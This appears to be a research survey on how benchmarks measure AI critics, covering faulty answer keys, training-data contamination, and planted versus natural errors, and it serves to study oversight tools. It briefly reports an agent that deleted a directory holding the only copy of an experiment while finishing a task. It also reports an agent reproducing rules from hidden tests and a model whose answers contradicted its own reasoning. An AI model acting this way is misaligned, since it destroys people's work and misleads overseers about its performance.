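For Recchia and colleagues' medical dataset, two clinicians answered each of 319 exam questions without seeing the official answer, and assessed a long answer by GPT-4. They spent a median of 29 minutes per question. In 97 cases (30%), neither clinician chose the official answer. The question may have been very hard, the official answer may have been wrong, or the clinicians, many of them trained in Britain, may have followed standards that differ from the American exam's. Recchia and colleagues excluded these questions from their results but kept them in the dataset, marked as unreliable, so other researchers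 can study them.

The clinicians' expectations may also have affected their labels. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician, who assessed the whole set, agreed with the official answers on 46% of the questions before being told and 58% afterwards. The other clinicians, who divided the second assessment among themselves, showed no such change.

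Another dataset has experts review AI-written arguments sentence by sentence. If only one reviewer objects to a sentence, the sentence counts as ambiguous and critics get no score for it. In the arguments about surgery, at least one of the two reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598. The scoring therefore leaves out 44% of the sentences a medical expert objected to.

The programming dataset shows that even experts can score low against an answer key. It includes GPT-4's explanations of why programs are correct or incorrect. Annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 explanations that reached the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues left these 323 out of their main analysis and used most of them in a separate test, in which a critic has to say what is wrong with an explanation whose conclusion is right. Human experts were 98% accurate at judging whether the programs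 worked, but on the separate test their accounts of what was wrong matched the key only 26% of the time.

A critic as good as those experts would therefore score 26%. One reason may be that the key used only one annotator's account of the problems, even when there were two. A critic that found a problem that only the other annotator described could be marked wrong.

### Errors missing from the key

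If the answer key is incomplete, a critic can lose points for finding real errors that the annotators missed. Suppose the key lists three errors, and a critic reports all three and two other real ones. Under the point-matching formula, three of its five claims match the key, so it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 3) = 0.75. It would have scored 1 if it had reported only the three listed errors.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) tested a system that looks for unstated limitations in scientific papers and examined 100 of its outputs that matched nothing in the answer key. In 40, the system had identified a real limitation but described it more specifically than the annotators had, for instance by naming one missing experiment where the key said only that there were too few. Another 27 were plausible concerns that no annotator had recorded. Only 13 were clearly incorrect, and the other 20 fell into other categories.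 The researchers were judging their own system, so they may have been generous, but even if they were wrong about half of the 67 real or plausible concerns, about a third of the 100 outputs would still have been wrongly counted as false alarms.

Better critics can lose more credit when an answer key misses errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that annotators had labelled correct but models had rejected. When the model was GPT-5-mini or stronger, most of the rejections identified critical errors that the annotators had missed. Smaller models often rejected proofs without good reason. The benchmark counts both kinds of rejection as mistakes. If 10 of 100 proofs labelled correct contain an unnoticed error, a perfect critic gets a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same as a critic that misses all ten errors and rejects ten sound proofs.

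A benchmark can avoid penalizing critics for finding real errors missing from its answer key by ignoring every objection that isn't in the key. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tests systems on 100 errors planted in ten papers and counts only how many of them each system finds. This means that critics aren't penalized for inventing errors either, which the paper lists among its limitations.

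A more laborious fix is to let critics add to the key. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which deals with false claims in medical answers, annotators and a language model flag possible errors and an adjudicator decides which are real, so the key can include errors that only the model noticed. But each new critic may raise objections that nobody has ruled on, so the adjudication has to continue. If it stops, later critics are graded against a key built partly from earlier critics' findings.

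### Questions without a settled answer

Some questions have no known answer to put in a key. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study questions in philosophy, decision theory and similar subjects, where nobody knows the truth or has a generally accepted way of finding it. They argue that people can still judge particular objections. For example, two philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that an objection is irrelevant, or that it targets a central claim.

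The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short texts, with 1,458 ratings. Raters score how central the attacked point is, how successfully the critique attacks it, how much of the critique is true, and how clear it is. They also record irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and they give an overall rating from 0 to 1.

One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because a statement about what someone believes is factual, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique objects that the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies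 that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same three raters gave it between 0.95 and 1. Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so a key that checks only the verdict would score them the same.

To see how far raters could agree, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques and two others rate some of them. The raters then discussed their differences in meetings that took seven or eight hours. They were told to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Three large disagreements remained, over how to interpret a text, how compelling an intuition was, and whether a text had already allowed for the objection. In at least one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was right.

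Some of this agreement came from the discussion. A fairer comparison uses ratings that people made independently. On 209 critiques both had rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by an average of 0.139 on a weighted measure that combines the separate ratings. The scores from GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.208.

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model's score mostly measures how closely it agrees with one person. A model could also guess the ratings from style, because the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves are nearly always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak. The dataset tests whether a model can rate critiques, which is a different skill from writing them. To test a new critic, people would have to rate its output themselves or use a model whose ratings they trusted.

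In mathematics and science, a benchmark could keep the disputed items and score critics by the share of experts who agree with them. If two of five experts place an error at one step, two at another and one at a third, a critic that named either of the first two steps could earn 0.4 of a point. This would restore some of the hard cases, but it would also reward agreement with experts who may all be wrong.

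*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes crediting an objection if a checker with limited time can confirm it from evidence the critic supplies, such as a counterexample. A critic could then earn credit on a problem that nobody has solved, or for objecting that a question is ambiguous, as with the fatigue question in Humanity's Last Exam. But if the critic raises no objection, the checker has nothing to confirm, and without a key nobody can tell whether the answer was sound or the critic missed an error.

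## Contamination and remembered answers

Contamination is the presence of test problems, solutions or labels in a model's training data. An answer key is of little use if the critic has already seen it, even if the key has no errors. Most critique benchmarks take their problems from public test sets that have been online for years, so some contamination is likely.

### What can leak

In the simplest kind of leak, the critic's training data includes a problem and its final answer. A critic that remembers that the pens cost 6 dollars can reject a solution that ends in 10 dollars. A re-solver makes the same comparison, but it has to solve the problem first. Remembering the answer doesn't help the critic explain the mistake in step 3.

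Remembering a worked solution helps a critic more than remembering only the final answer. If the critic remembers that the calculation runs 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8, 8 − 2 = 6, it can compare the two solutions line by line and see that they differ at the last step. This helps the critic locate the error and perhaps explain it, but only on problems whose solutions it has seen. The critic may also wrongly reject a valid solution that uses a different method.

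The critique item itself can also leak, along with its label. ProcessBench stores the problem, the solution under review and the number of the first wrong step in one record, and Zheng and colleagues put the dataset online. A model that had memorised the record could give that number without reading the solution.

The effect of remembered answers on verdict accuracy is easy to estimate. Suppose a critic remembers the answers to a share $r$ of the items and always judges those correctly, while its accuracy on the rest is $a$. Its measured accuracy is

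$$a_{\text{measured}} = r + (1-r)a$$

If a critic remembers the answers to 30% of items and judges 70% of the rest correctly, its verdict accuracy is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%. Suppose it can properly explain its verdict on 50% of items, whether or not it remembers the answer. The gap between its verdict accuracy and the share of verdicts it can explain would be 29 points, compared with 20 points if no answers had leaked.

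Remembering a fraction $r$ of the answers adds $r(1-a)$ to the score of a critic whose accuracy is otherwise $a$, so weak critics gain most. With 30% of answers remembered, a critic that would otherwise score 50% gets 65%, and one that would score 90% gets 93%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. Rankings can also change if critics remember different amounts. A critic that would otherwise score 70% gets 79% with 30% of answers remembered, which beats an uncontaminated critic that is right 75% of the time.

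*BenchChecker* (2026) found a similar pattern in bug-fixing when it removed contaminated cases from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and recalculated the scores of the ten leading entries. All ten scores fell by more than 20% of their original value on bugs rated at one to four hours' work, but by less than 10% on quicker ones. The study suggests that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. But they may not have remembered a larger share of the hard bugs, because remembering the same share raises a low score by a larger percentage.

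Remembering the answer helps a critic much less when it has to name the faulty step. A critic that knew only the final answers in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench would score 100% under a final-answer key. Under ProcessBench's rule, it would correctly approve all 241 sound solutions but wrongly approve the 259 that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. It would have to guess the faulty step in the 500 solutions with wrong answers, and if it guessed at random, its F1 would be only about 14. A real critic would do better, since knowing that an answer is wrong gives it a reason to keep looking for the mistake.

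### Which problems the benchmarks reuse

| Benchmark | Source of problems | Solutions to judge |
|---|---|---|
| CriticBench (Luo and colleagues) | GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA | New, from PaLM-2 |
| CriticBench (Lin and colleagues) | GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval, MBPP and 11 others | New, from eight models |
| ProcessBench | GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, Omni-MATH | New, from 12 models |
| *RealCritic* | GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, GPQA Diamond and four others | New, from several models |
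| FindTheFlaws (Recchia and colleagues) | GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, among others | From models, some rewritten by experts |

(HumanEval and MBPP contain programming problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.)

When these benchmarks first came out, their use of new solutions protected them from a leak of labelled items. But the answers to the problems were already public, and often so were worked solutions.

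### Evidence that the problems have leaked

One way to detect a leak is to show a model only the start of a test question and let it continue. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set. They gave each model the first 60% of each question, then counted how often it reproduced the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the right final answer.

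Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. In one case, a related Qwen model was given only the part of a question that asked how many integers n greater than 1 had some property. It filled in the property, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7.

A model can guess some endings without having seen the problem, so newer problems are an important control. Given the first 60% of each of 100 problems from a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, the Qwen model completed none. The AIME, an American competition, allows a closer comparison because the model was tested on two years of it. It completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025. The numbers are small, but it is hard to see why the 2024 problems would be so much more predictable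 unless the model had seen them.

Leakage varies between problem sets. The same model completed just one of 272 questions from Minerva Math, which *RealCritic* also uses.

Wu and colleagues also found coherent chains of reasoning and program code in the continuations. They take this as a sign that the training data included detailed solutions as well as answers. It is less certain that the solutions leaked than that the questions did, because a model good at mathematics can write its own solution once it has recalled the question.

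These results matter for ProcessBench because 12 of the 17 open critics that Zheng and colleagues tested were Qwen models. When they trained their own step-checker, they removed training examples whose problems also appeared in ProcessBench. But they started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the model that could complete the MATH-500 questions, and filtering couldn't remove what it had already learned. Even so, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored only 25.7 on the MATH part of ProcessBench when used directly as a critic, so memorizing the problems evidently didn't make it good at finding mistakes in solutions to them.

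Contamination can also make useless training look effective. Wu and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 but gave no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. They think the training made the model better at retrieving answers it had memorised. The comparison isn't perfect, because arithmetic is very different from competition mathematics. Still, if training raises a critic's score on old problems, its developers should check that the score also rises on new ones.

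*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for leaked questions without showing the model any part of them. The researchers used four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Any other question from the test set counted as leaked if the model then wrote it out with the right answer. The match had to be exact except for spacing and capitalization.

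| Base model | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 96.3% | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For HumanEval, a match required the whole reference program, so those figures measure leaked solutions. Two of the models reproduced a typo, "examble", from one of the problems. For GSM8K, a match required only the question and the final number. In a published example, ERNIE also wrote out the worked solutions, but the researchers didn't count how often this happened.

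When the researchers marked every leaked GSM8K item as wrong, ERNIE's score on the set fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The 17.2% is a lower limit on its ability, since it could probably have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. Strong critics can solve nearly all GSM8K problems themselves, so the leak may do little to inflate their scores, and leaks of harder problems matter more.

The zeros for MATH-500 don't show that it was absent from the models' training data. The test works best if a model was trained on the questions one after another in a single file, as ERNIE apparently was with GSM8K. A model trained on the same questions scattered across the web might be able to finish each one but not recite the next.

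### The control with redefined operators

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used a method called CoDeC, which compares how predictable a test item is to a model when the item appears alone and when it follows another item from the same set. An unfamiliar item usually becomes more predictable, because the other item shows the model what to expect, but a memorised item can become less predictable, because the extra text disrupts recall. The contamination score is the share of items that become less predictable.

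On GSM8K, four small models from different developers scored between 21.2% and 78.1%. Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates the benchmark, scored 1.3%. The four models also scored higher than Pythia on MATH, but Pythia scored about 15% there, so the method produces some false positives.

Senatorov and colleagues then made a version of GSM8K in which the four arithmetic operators had new meanings. For example, a + b might mean a + b − 2. They kept each word problem and its sequence of operations, added the new definitions to the prompt, and recalculated the answers. The contamination score dropped to 0.0% for every model.

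Their conclusion that only memorisation can explain the difference does not follow, because the altered items also share a new block of definitions, and seeing one such block makes the next easier to predict. That alone would push the score towards zero, even if a model remembered the original problem. The comparison with Pythia is better evidence that GSM8K leaked.

In another experiment, Qwen3-4B, one of the four models, had to write out its calculation in steps and then state an answer. The steps led to the right answer under the new definitions 44% of the time, but the stated answer was right only 0.2% of the time. In 42% of cases, the stated answer was the answer to the original GSM8K problem. Senatorov and colleagues attribute this to memory, though the model could also have got those answers by using ordinary arithmetic. Either way, its stated answers usually didn't follow from its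 steps. A critic's verdict might likewise not follow from its explanation.

### Little evidence on critique items themselves

All this evidence concerns the underlying problems. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many labelled items current models have memorised from ProcessBench or either CriticBench.

Researchers sometimes guard against a known overlap. PRMBench, another test of step-checkers, reuses material from PRM800K, a large set of solutions in which people labelled each step. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results.

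The nearest thing to a measurement of contamination's effect comes from reward models, which learn to pick the better of two responses. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found that its training data shared prompts with RewardBench, a test of such models. After the developers removed the overlap, cutting the data from about 80,000 pairs to 77,000, the retrained models scored higher. So overlap doesn't always inflate a score. A shared prompt may come with different responses, and then it doesn't reveal which of the test's responses is marked as better.

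Grading keys can probably leak too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro, an AI agent, stated rules found only in a benchmark's hidden tests while solving 9 of 63 computer tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a chorale, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, though the task specified none. An automatic judge counted the cases, and the model may have guessed some of the rules, but the increase from one task to nine is suspicious.

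When developers clean their training data, they may miss critique benchmarks altogether. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports scanning for 208 benchmarks but removing matches only for the 18 on which it gives results. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough search of the data used in later stages of training, which also looked for paraphrases and leaked methods. The search removed only about 0.09% of the samples, but these matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked, so a small amount of contaminated data can affect a much larger share of a test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that exact matching is also not enough, because discussions and fragments of solutions can remain after the original question is removed.

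Researchers could measure the effect of contamination on critics by combining existing methods. They could use partial questions to find out which problems a critic remembers, then compare its verdicts and explanations on those problems with those it gives on the rest. They would also need to test a critic that remembers none of the problems, because well-known problems may simply be easier. If contamination works as expected, remembered answers should improve the first critic's verdicts more than its explanations.

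### Which defence stops which leak

| Defence | Final answer | Worked solution | Labelled item |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flawed solutions to old problems | No | No | Until models train on them |
| Altered problems | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Fresh problems | Until models train on them | Until models train on them | Until models train on them |
| Private items based on public problems | No | No | Yes |
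| Private items based on new problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the main critique benchmarks use newly generated solutions. Generating these takes little effort, and a benchmark's makers can do it again whenever the old items leak. But people have to label the new solutions each time, unless the benchmark checks only final answers.

Altering a problem makes the remembered answer wrong. If a pack of 3 pens costs 5 dollars instead of 2, the four packs cost 20 dollars, the 25% discount takes off 5, and the right total is 15. A critic that relies on the remembered 6 will reject a correct solution. But the remembered method still works, and a solution that adds the discount instead of subtracting it still goes wrong at step 3. Developers may also have trained a model on similar variants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions models trained on benchmark problems with only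 the numbers changed.

Altering a question is also an easy way to catch a critic that relies on memory. A tester could change the price but keep the original solution, which was correct for the old price. A critic that recognises the solution may approve it, while one that checks it against the question should notice the wrong price.

Fresh problems protect against all three leaks at first. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this by hiding an answer option in multiple-choice questions and asking models to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some hidden options, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. But new problems are expensive and can leak as soon as someone publishes them, as Hou, Jiao and colleagues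 (2026) point out in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*.

Hou and colleagues try to suppress memorised answers while the model is writing. When its output starts to follow its single most likely response, their method makes the next word of that response no more likely than the second most likely word. They warn against judging such methods by average scores. If a method leaves half the questions too easy for the model and makes the other half too hard, the average can look right even though the method corrected none of them. They tested the method on models that solve problems, so it is unclear how well it would work on critics.

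Private items based on new problems protect best against contamination, provided they stay private. Testing a model through a company's online service means sending the company the items, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that users' questions to models can end up in later training data. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the labels, which is a serious drawback when experts disagree about so many of them. A benchmark's makers could partly address this by publishing a random sample of items for inspection and retiring those items from scoring.

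## Which errors the benchmarks contain and which ones matter

Even a benchmark with fresh, private items and a reliable answer key lacks content validity if its errors don't resemble the ones an overseer has to catch. Some benchmarks use natural errors, which a model or person made while trying to be right, and others use inserted errors, which someone planted to make a test item. Inserted errors take less work to produce and come with a known answer, but critics often find them easier to catch.

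### When planted errors are too easy

To produce training data for a critic, Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct plant mistakes in correct mathematical solutions and then criticise the results. The model misapplied a basic property of absolute values in one case and used the wrong price range in another. Its planted mistakes were mostly simple arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables, and it often repeated itself.

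Training on 170,000 examples of this data lowered the share of the critic's corrections that were right from 53.0% to 49.0%. A critic trained on critiques of natural mistakes, with no other help, levelled off at about 55%.

Mahmud made a cleaner comparison in hardware design. For 42 circuits, the benchmark had both a natural bug, written by a model trying to get the circuit right, and a planted bug that changed a single operator. Twelve critics made 504 judgements of each kind. They missed 28 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 planted ones (1.8%), and wrongly rejected the correct circuits about equally often in both conditions. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a model's own bug is in code that it wrote to look right. Verdict accuracy differed little because the critics caught most bugs of both kinds, but someone relying on the planted bugs would have expected about a third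 as many misses.

The gap was much larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested a system that holds back doubtful answers to questions about a database. For errors that only a language model could judge, the system held back 70% to 90% of the planted ones, but it held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the answering model had actually produced. It also held back between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so it hardly distinguished natural errors from correct answers.

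### CriticGPT's two test sets

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on both kinds of error, in answers that were mostly Python code.

For the first set, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also ran a critic on the altered code and were supposed to check that it missed the bug at least one time in three. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler. The second set contained answers that a human rater had marked down for a clear fault.

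Neither set is a fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes. The planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to find. The natural bugs were easier because raters had already caught every one of them. The natural set therefore leaves out the bugs that raters overlooked, which are the main reason to want a critic.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, compared with 63% on natural bugs. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. On natural bugs, one version was less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to more cautious critiques and less training compute. A search procedure that produced longer critiques made up the difference. If they had tested only on planted bugs, they might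 not have noticed the problem.

### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

Even among natural errors, how easily a critic catches them depends heavily on which model made them. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge mathematical solutions by 15 models. It caught 68% of the flawed solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to the stronger model's errors coming from harder problems.

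Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Stronger models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. For example, the tidy solution left out the case where two people both pick the prime number 2. When Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors, it found fewer in solutions by stronger models.

Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share some weaknesses, which could explain part of the drop. But nearly all the critics showed the same trend, in general knowledge and verbal reasoning as well as mathematics.

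A critic that catches 17% of flawed solutions has a balanced accuracy of at most 58.5%, even if it approves every sound one. A critic that catches 68% can reach 84%. Differences between critics shrink when the solutions come from strong models. GPT-4o was clearly more useful than the small Qwen2.5-7B for filtering weak models' solutions, but its advantage was much smaller for strong models' solutions. A benchmark built from weak models' solutions can therefore overstate the benefit of using a better critic.

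This is a problem for the established benchmarks. ProcessBench uses solutions by open models from 2024 or earlier, and the first CriticBench uses answers from PaLM-2. Critics have improved since then, but they now have to check the work of newer models, whose mistakes are probably harder to spot. A critic's score on an old benchmark will therefore tend to overstate how many of these mistakes it would catch. Zhou and colleagues' results don't show the size of the overstatement for today's critics, because the critics they tested are also out of date. A developer could measure it by collecting solutions to the same problems from old and new models and reporting a separate catch rate for each.

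### Frontier models' answers to olympiad problems

*Hard2Verify* (2025) attempted to bring the solutions up to date. It used 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one step-by-step solution per problem, without tools. After the researchers removed unsuitable responses, such as those with a few very dense steps, 200 solutions remained.

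Mathematicians with access to the official solutions then judged all 1,860 steps, and each batch went through three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours. As in a competition, they failed steps that relied on unjustified claims or built on an earlier mistake. They marked 780 steps (42%) as wrong.

The researchers tested 29 critics on three tasks. The scores below use ProcessBench's harmonic mean.

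| Critic | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Locating the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had scored 78.3 at locating mistakes in ProcessBench. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell even further, from 58.0 to 2.5. The published figures imply that Llama approved about 98% of the correct solutions and found the first mistake in about 1% of the flawed ones.

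Stronger authors can't explain all of these drops, because the problems were also harder and the marking was stricter. Some of the location scores also depend on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 when it had to judge every step and the researchers took the first step it rejected as its answer.

The three models that wrote the benchmark's solutions also acted as critics, and all three found Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes the easiest to catch. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding, since Claude was the weakest of the three at solving the problems. But Gemini's mistakes were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more solutions that were fully correct. A model's overall ability is evidently only a rough guide to how hard its mistakes are to catch.

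### Faults that a short problem leaves out

Some of the mistakes critics missed in *Hard2Verify* were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed an identity held in general but proved it at only one point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases but left out the case where a certain number is even. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, approved both steps.

Short problems with a single answer contain few faults of this kind, because the question supplies everything the solver needs and defines what counts as an answer. Suppose the customer in the pen problem wants 13 pens. A solution that charges for 4⅓ packs assumes, without saying so, that the shop will split a pack. A solution that stops at the price before the discount has misread the requirement. A report on the shop's prices could lead with the 25% discount and mention only on its last page that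 prices went up the week before. Every sentence might be true, so a critic that checked them one by one would find no errors.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how well people notice omissions. They used 400 everyday moral situations, each with an image, a short text and a model's explanation of whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some explanations intact and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 participants saw one explanation and said whether it contained an error.

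| Explanation | People who reported an error | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |
| Intact | 15.5% | – |

When the explanation was intact, 15.5% of people still reported an error. An omission raised that rate by only about 24 points, while a contradiction raised it by more than 50. People who missed an error trusted the explanation about as much as people who were shown an intact one. In 27.5% of omission cases, the participant missed the error and also either agreed strongly with the verdict or trusted the model. This was about twice the rate for the other two kinds of error.

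The models also missed omissions, but how often depended heavily on the prompt. When asked generally to look for errors, they detected 31% of omissions. When the prompt listed the types of error, they detected 79%, and the share of intact explanations they flagged stayed at 20%. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they detected 90% but flagged half of the intact explanations. A benchmark that names the type of error in its prompt may therefore overstate how often a critic would notice an omission unprompted.

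Omissions were also the most common fault in explanations that the six models wrote without interference. Park and colleagues put the figure at 56% to 68%. This may be a share of the errors found rather than of all explanations, because elsewhere they report an overall error rate of only 19% to 26% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also did the counting, although people checked a sample and agreed with 92% of its judgements. The finding that omissions were the most common fault is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

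The study also has some bearing on misleading emphasis. When Park and colleagues reworded explanations to sound certain, the share of participants who reported an error fell from 47.0% to 40.5%, while participants' trust hardly changed. An overseer may need the most help with answers that sound confident, and a benchmark of terse mathematical solutions can't show whether a critic gives that help.

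Moral judgement is an unusual domain, and some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. But *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports a similar result for research papers. All the AI reviewers struggled with planted omissions, and every one of them missed the same 7 of the 100 planted errors.

### Natural errors in realistic work

Several benchmarks from 2026 use errors that occurred in real work. For code review, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from 98 public software projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs before the project accepted the code change. The other half got past the reviewers and were later reported and fixed. A critic received the proposed change and the project as it stood at the time, and could explore the code. A bug counted as caught if one of the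 critic's first five comments identified it.

The best critic, based on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, about five months older, caught 47.7%. This is rapid progress on realistic errors, but Opus 5 did better on the half of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed (79.6%) than on the half they had missed (64.2%). A benchmark built only from reviewers' comments, as many are, would have left out the harder half. CriticGPT's set of natural bugs has the same bias.

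The critics also did much worse on another 800 tasks from two private codebases at a large company. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, and the rest required knowledge of other files or of how the program behaved when it ran. That difference accounted for about a fifth of the gap in performance. Critics may also have known less about the private code, which the researchers say was certainly not in the models' training data.

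A critic's score also depends on what the benchmark counts as an error. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), review tools found only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. But those issues aren't necessarily bugs, and the tools often commented on different aspects of the code, so some of the shortfall may reflect different priorities.

For research papers, the main collection of natural errors is SPOT, which *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced. It contains 91 errors from 83 manuscripts whose authors acknowledged the errors, either by withdrawing the paper or in a reply to a critic. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used the 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* cites a study in which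 the best system found 71.6% of planted errors. The comparison only weakly suggests that natural errors are harder to find, because the papers and systems were different and a sample of 29 errors leaves large uncertainty.

Mistakes are even harder to find in long agent runs, where an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to repair software or operate a computer, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in real software engineering and computer use runs, which averaged about 30 steps. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. When six leading models tried to find these mistakes, the best accuracy was 26.8% in software engineering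 and 32.3% in computer use, and accuracy fell as runs got longer.

A small model that the researchers trained on the same kind of labels did better than all six. This suggests that performance depends partly on practice, though the model may also have learned the annotators' conventions. The model also worked on scientific tasks, which it hadn't trained on, so conventions probably aren't the whole explanation.

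*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar difficulty in locating the decisive mistake in 1,140 failed runs. The mistake came a median of 48 steps before the end. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method identified the exact step 13.2% of the time, and the paper's own method raised this to 24.1%.

Some of the worst faults don't make a run fail. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. This destroyed the only copy of a long-running experiment and lost weeks of computation. The agent finished the project, so the automatic test recorded a success. A critique benchmark that took its labels from that test would penalize a critic for objecting to the deletion.

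Even this benchmark excludes some failed runs from its analysis of first mistakes, because they contained no single decisive mistake to mark. An overseer would still want to know that those runs had failed.

### The case for planting errors

Researchers still have good reasons to plant errors, mainly that they know what is wrong and where. Natural errors need someone to find and confirm them, and that person can make mistakes. Mahmud's natural bugs originally included six circuits that weren't faulty but had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that critics seemed to miss. McAleese and colleagues also found that contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug.

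Planting errors also gives researchers control over difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of four types in 30 papers, at three levels of severity, and kept a clean copy of each paper, so researchers could check whether a reviewer that catches blatant mathematical errors also catches subtle ones. Natural errors rarely cover every combination of type and severity. Planting is also easier to scale up. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) used language models to produce 713 pairs of papers and errors, almost eight times as many errors as SPOT has.

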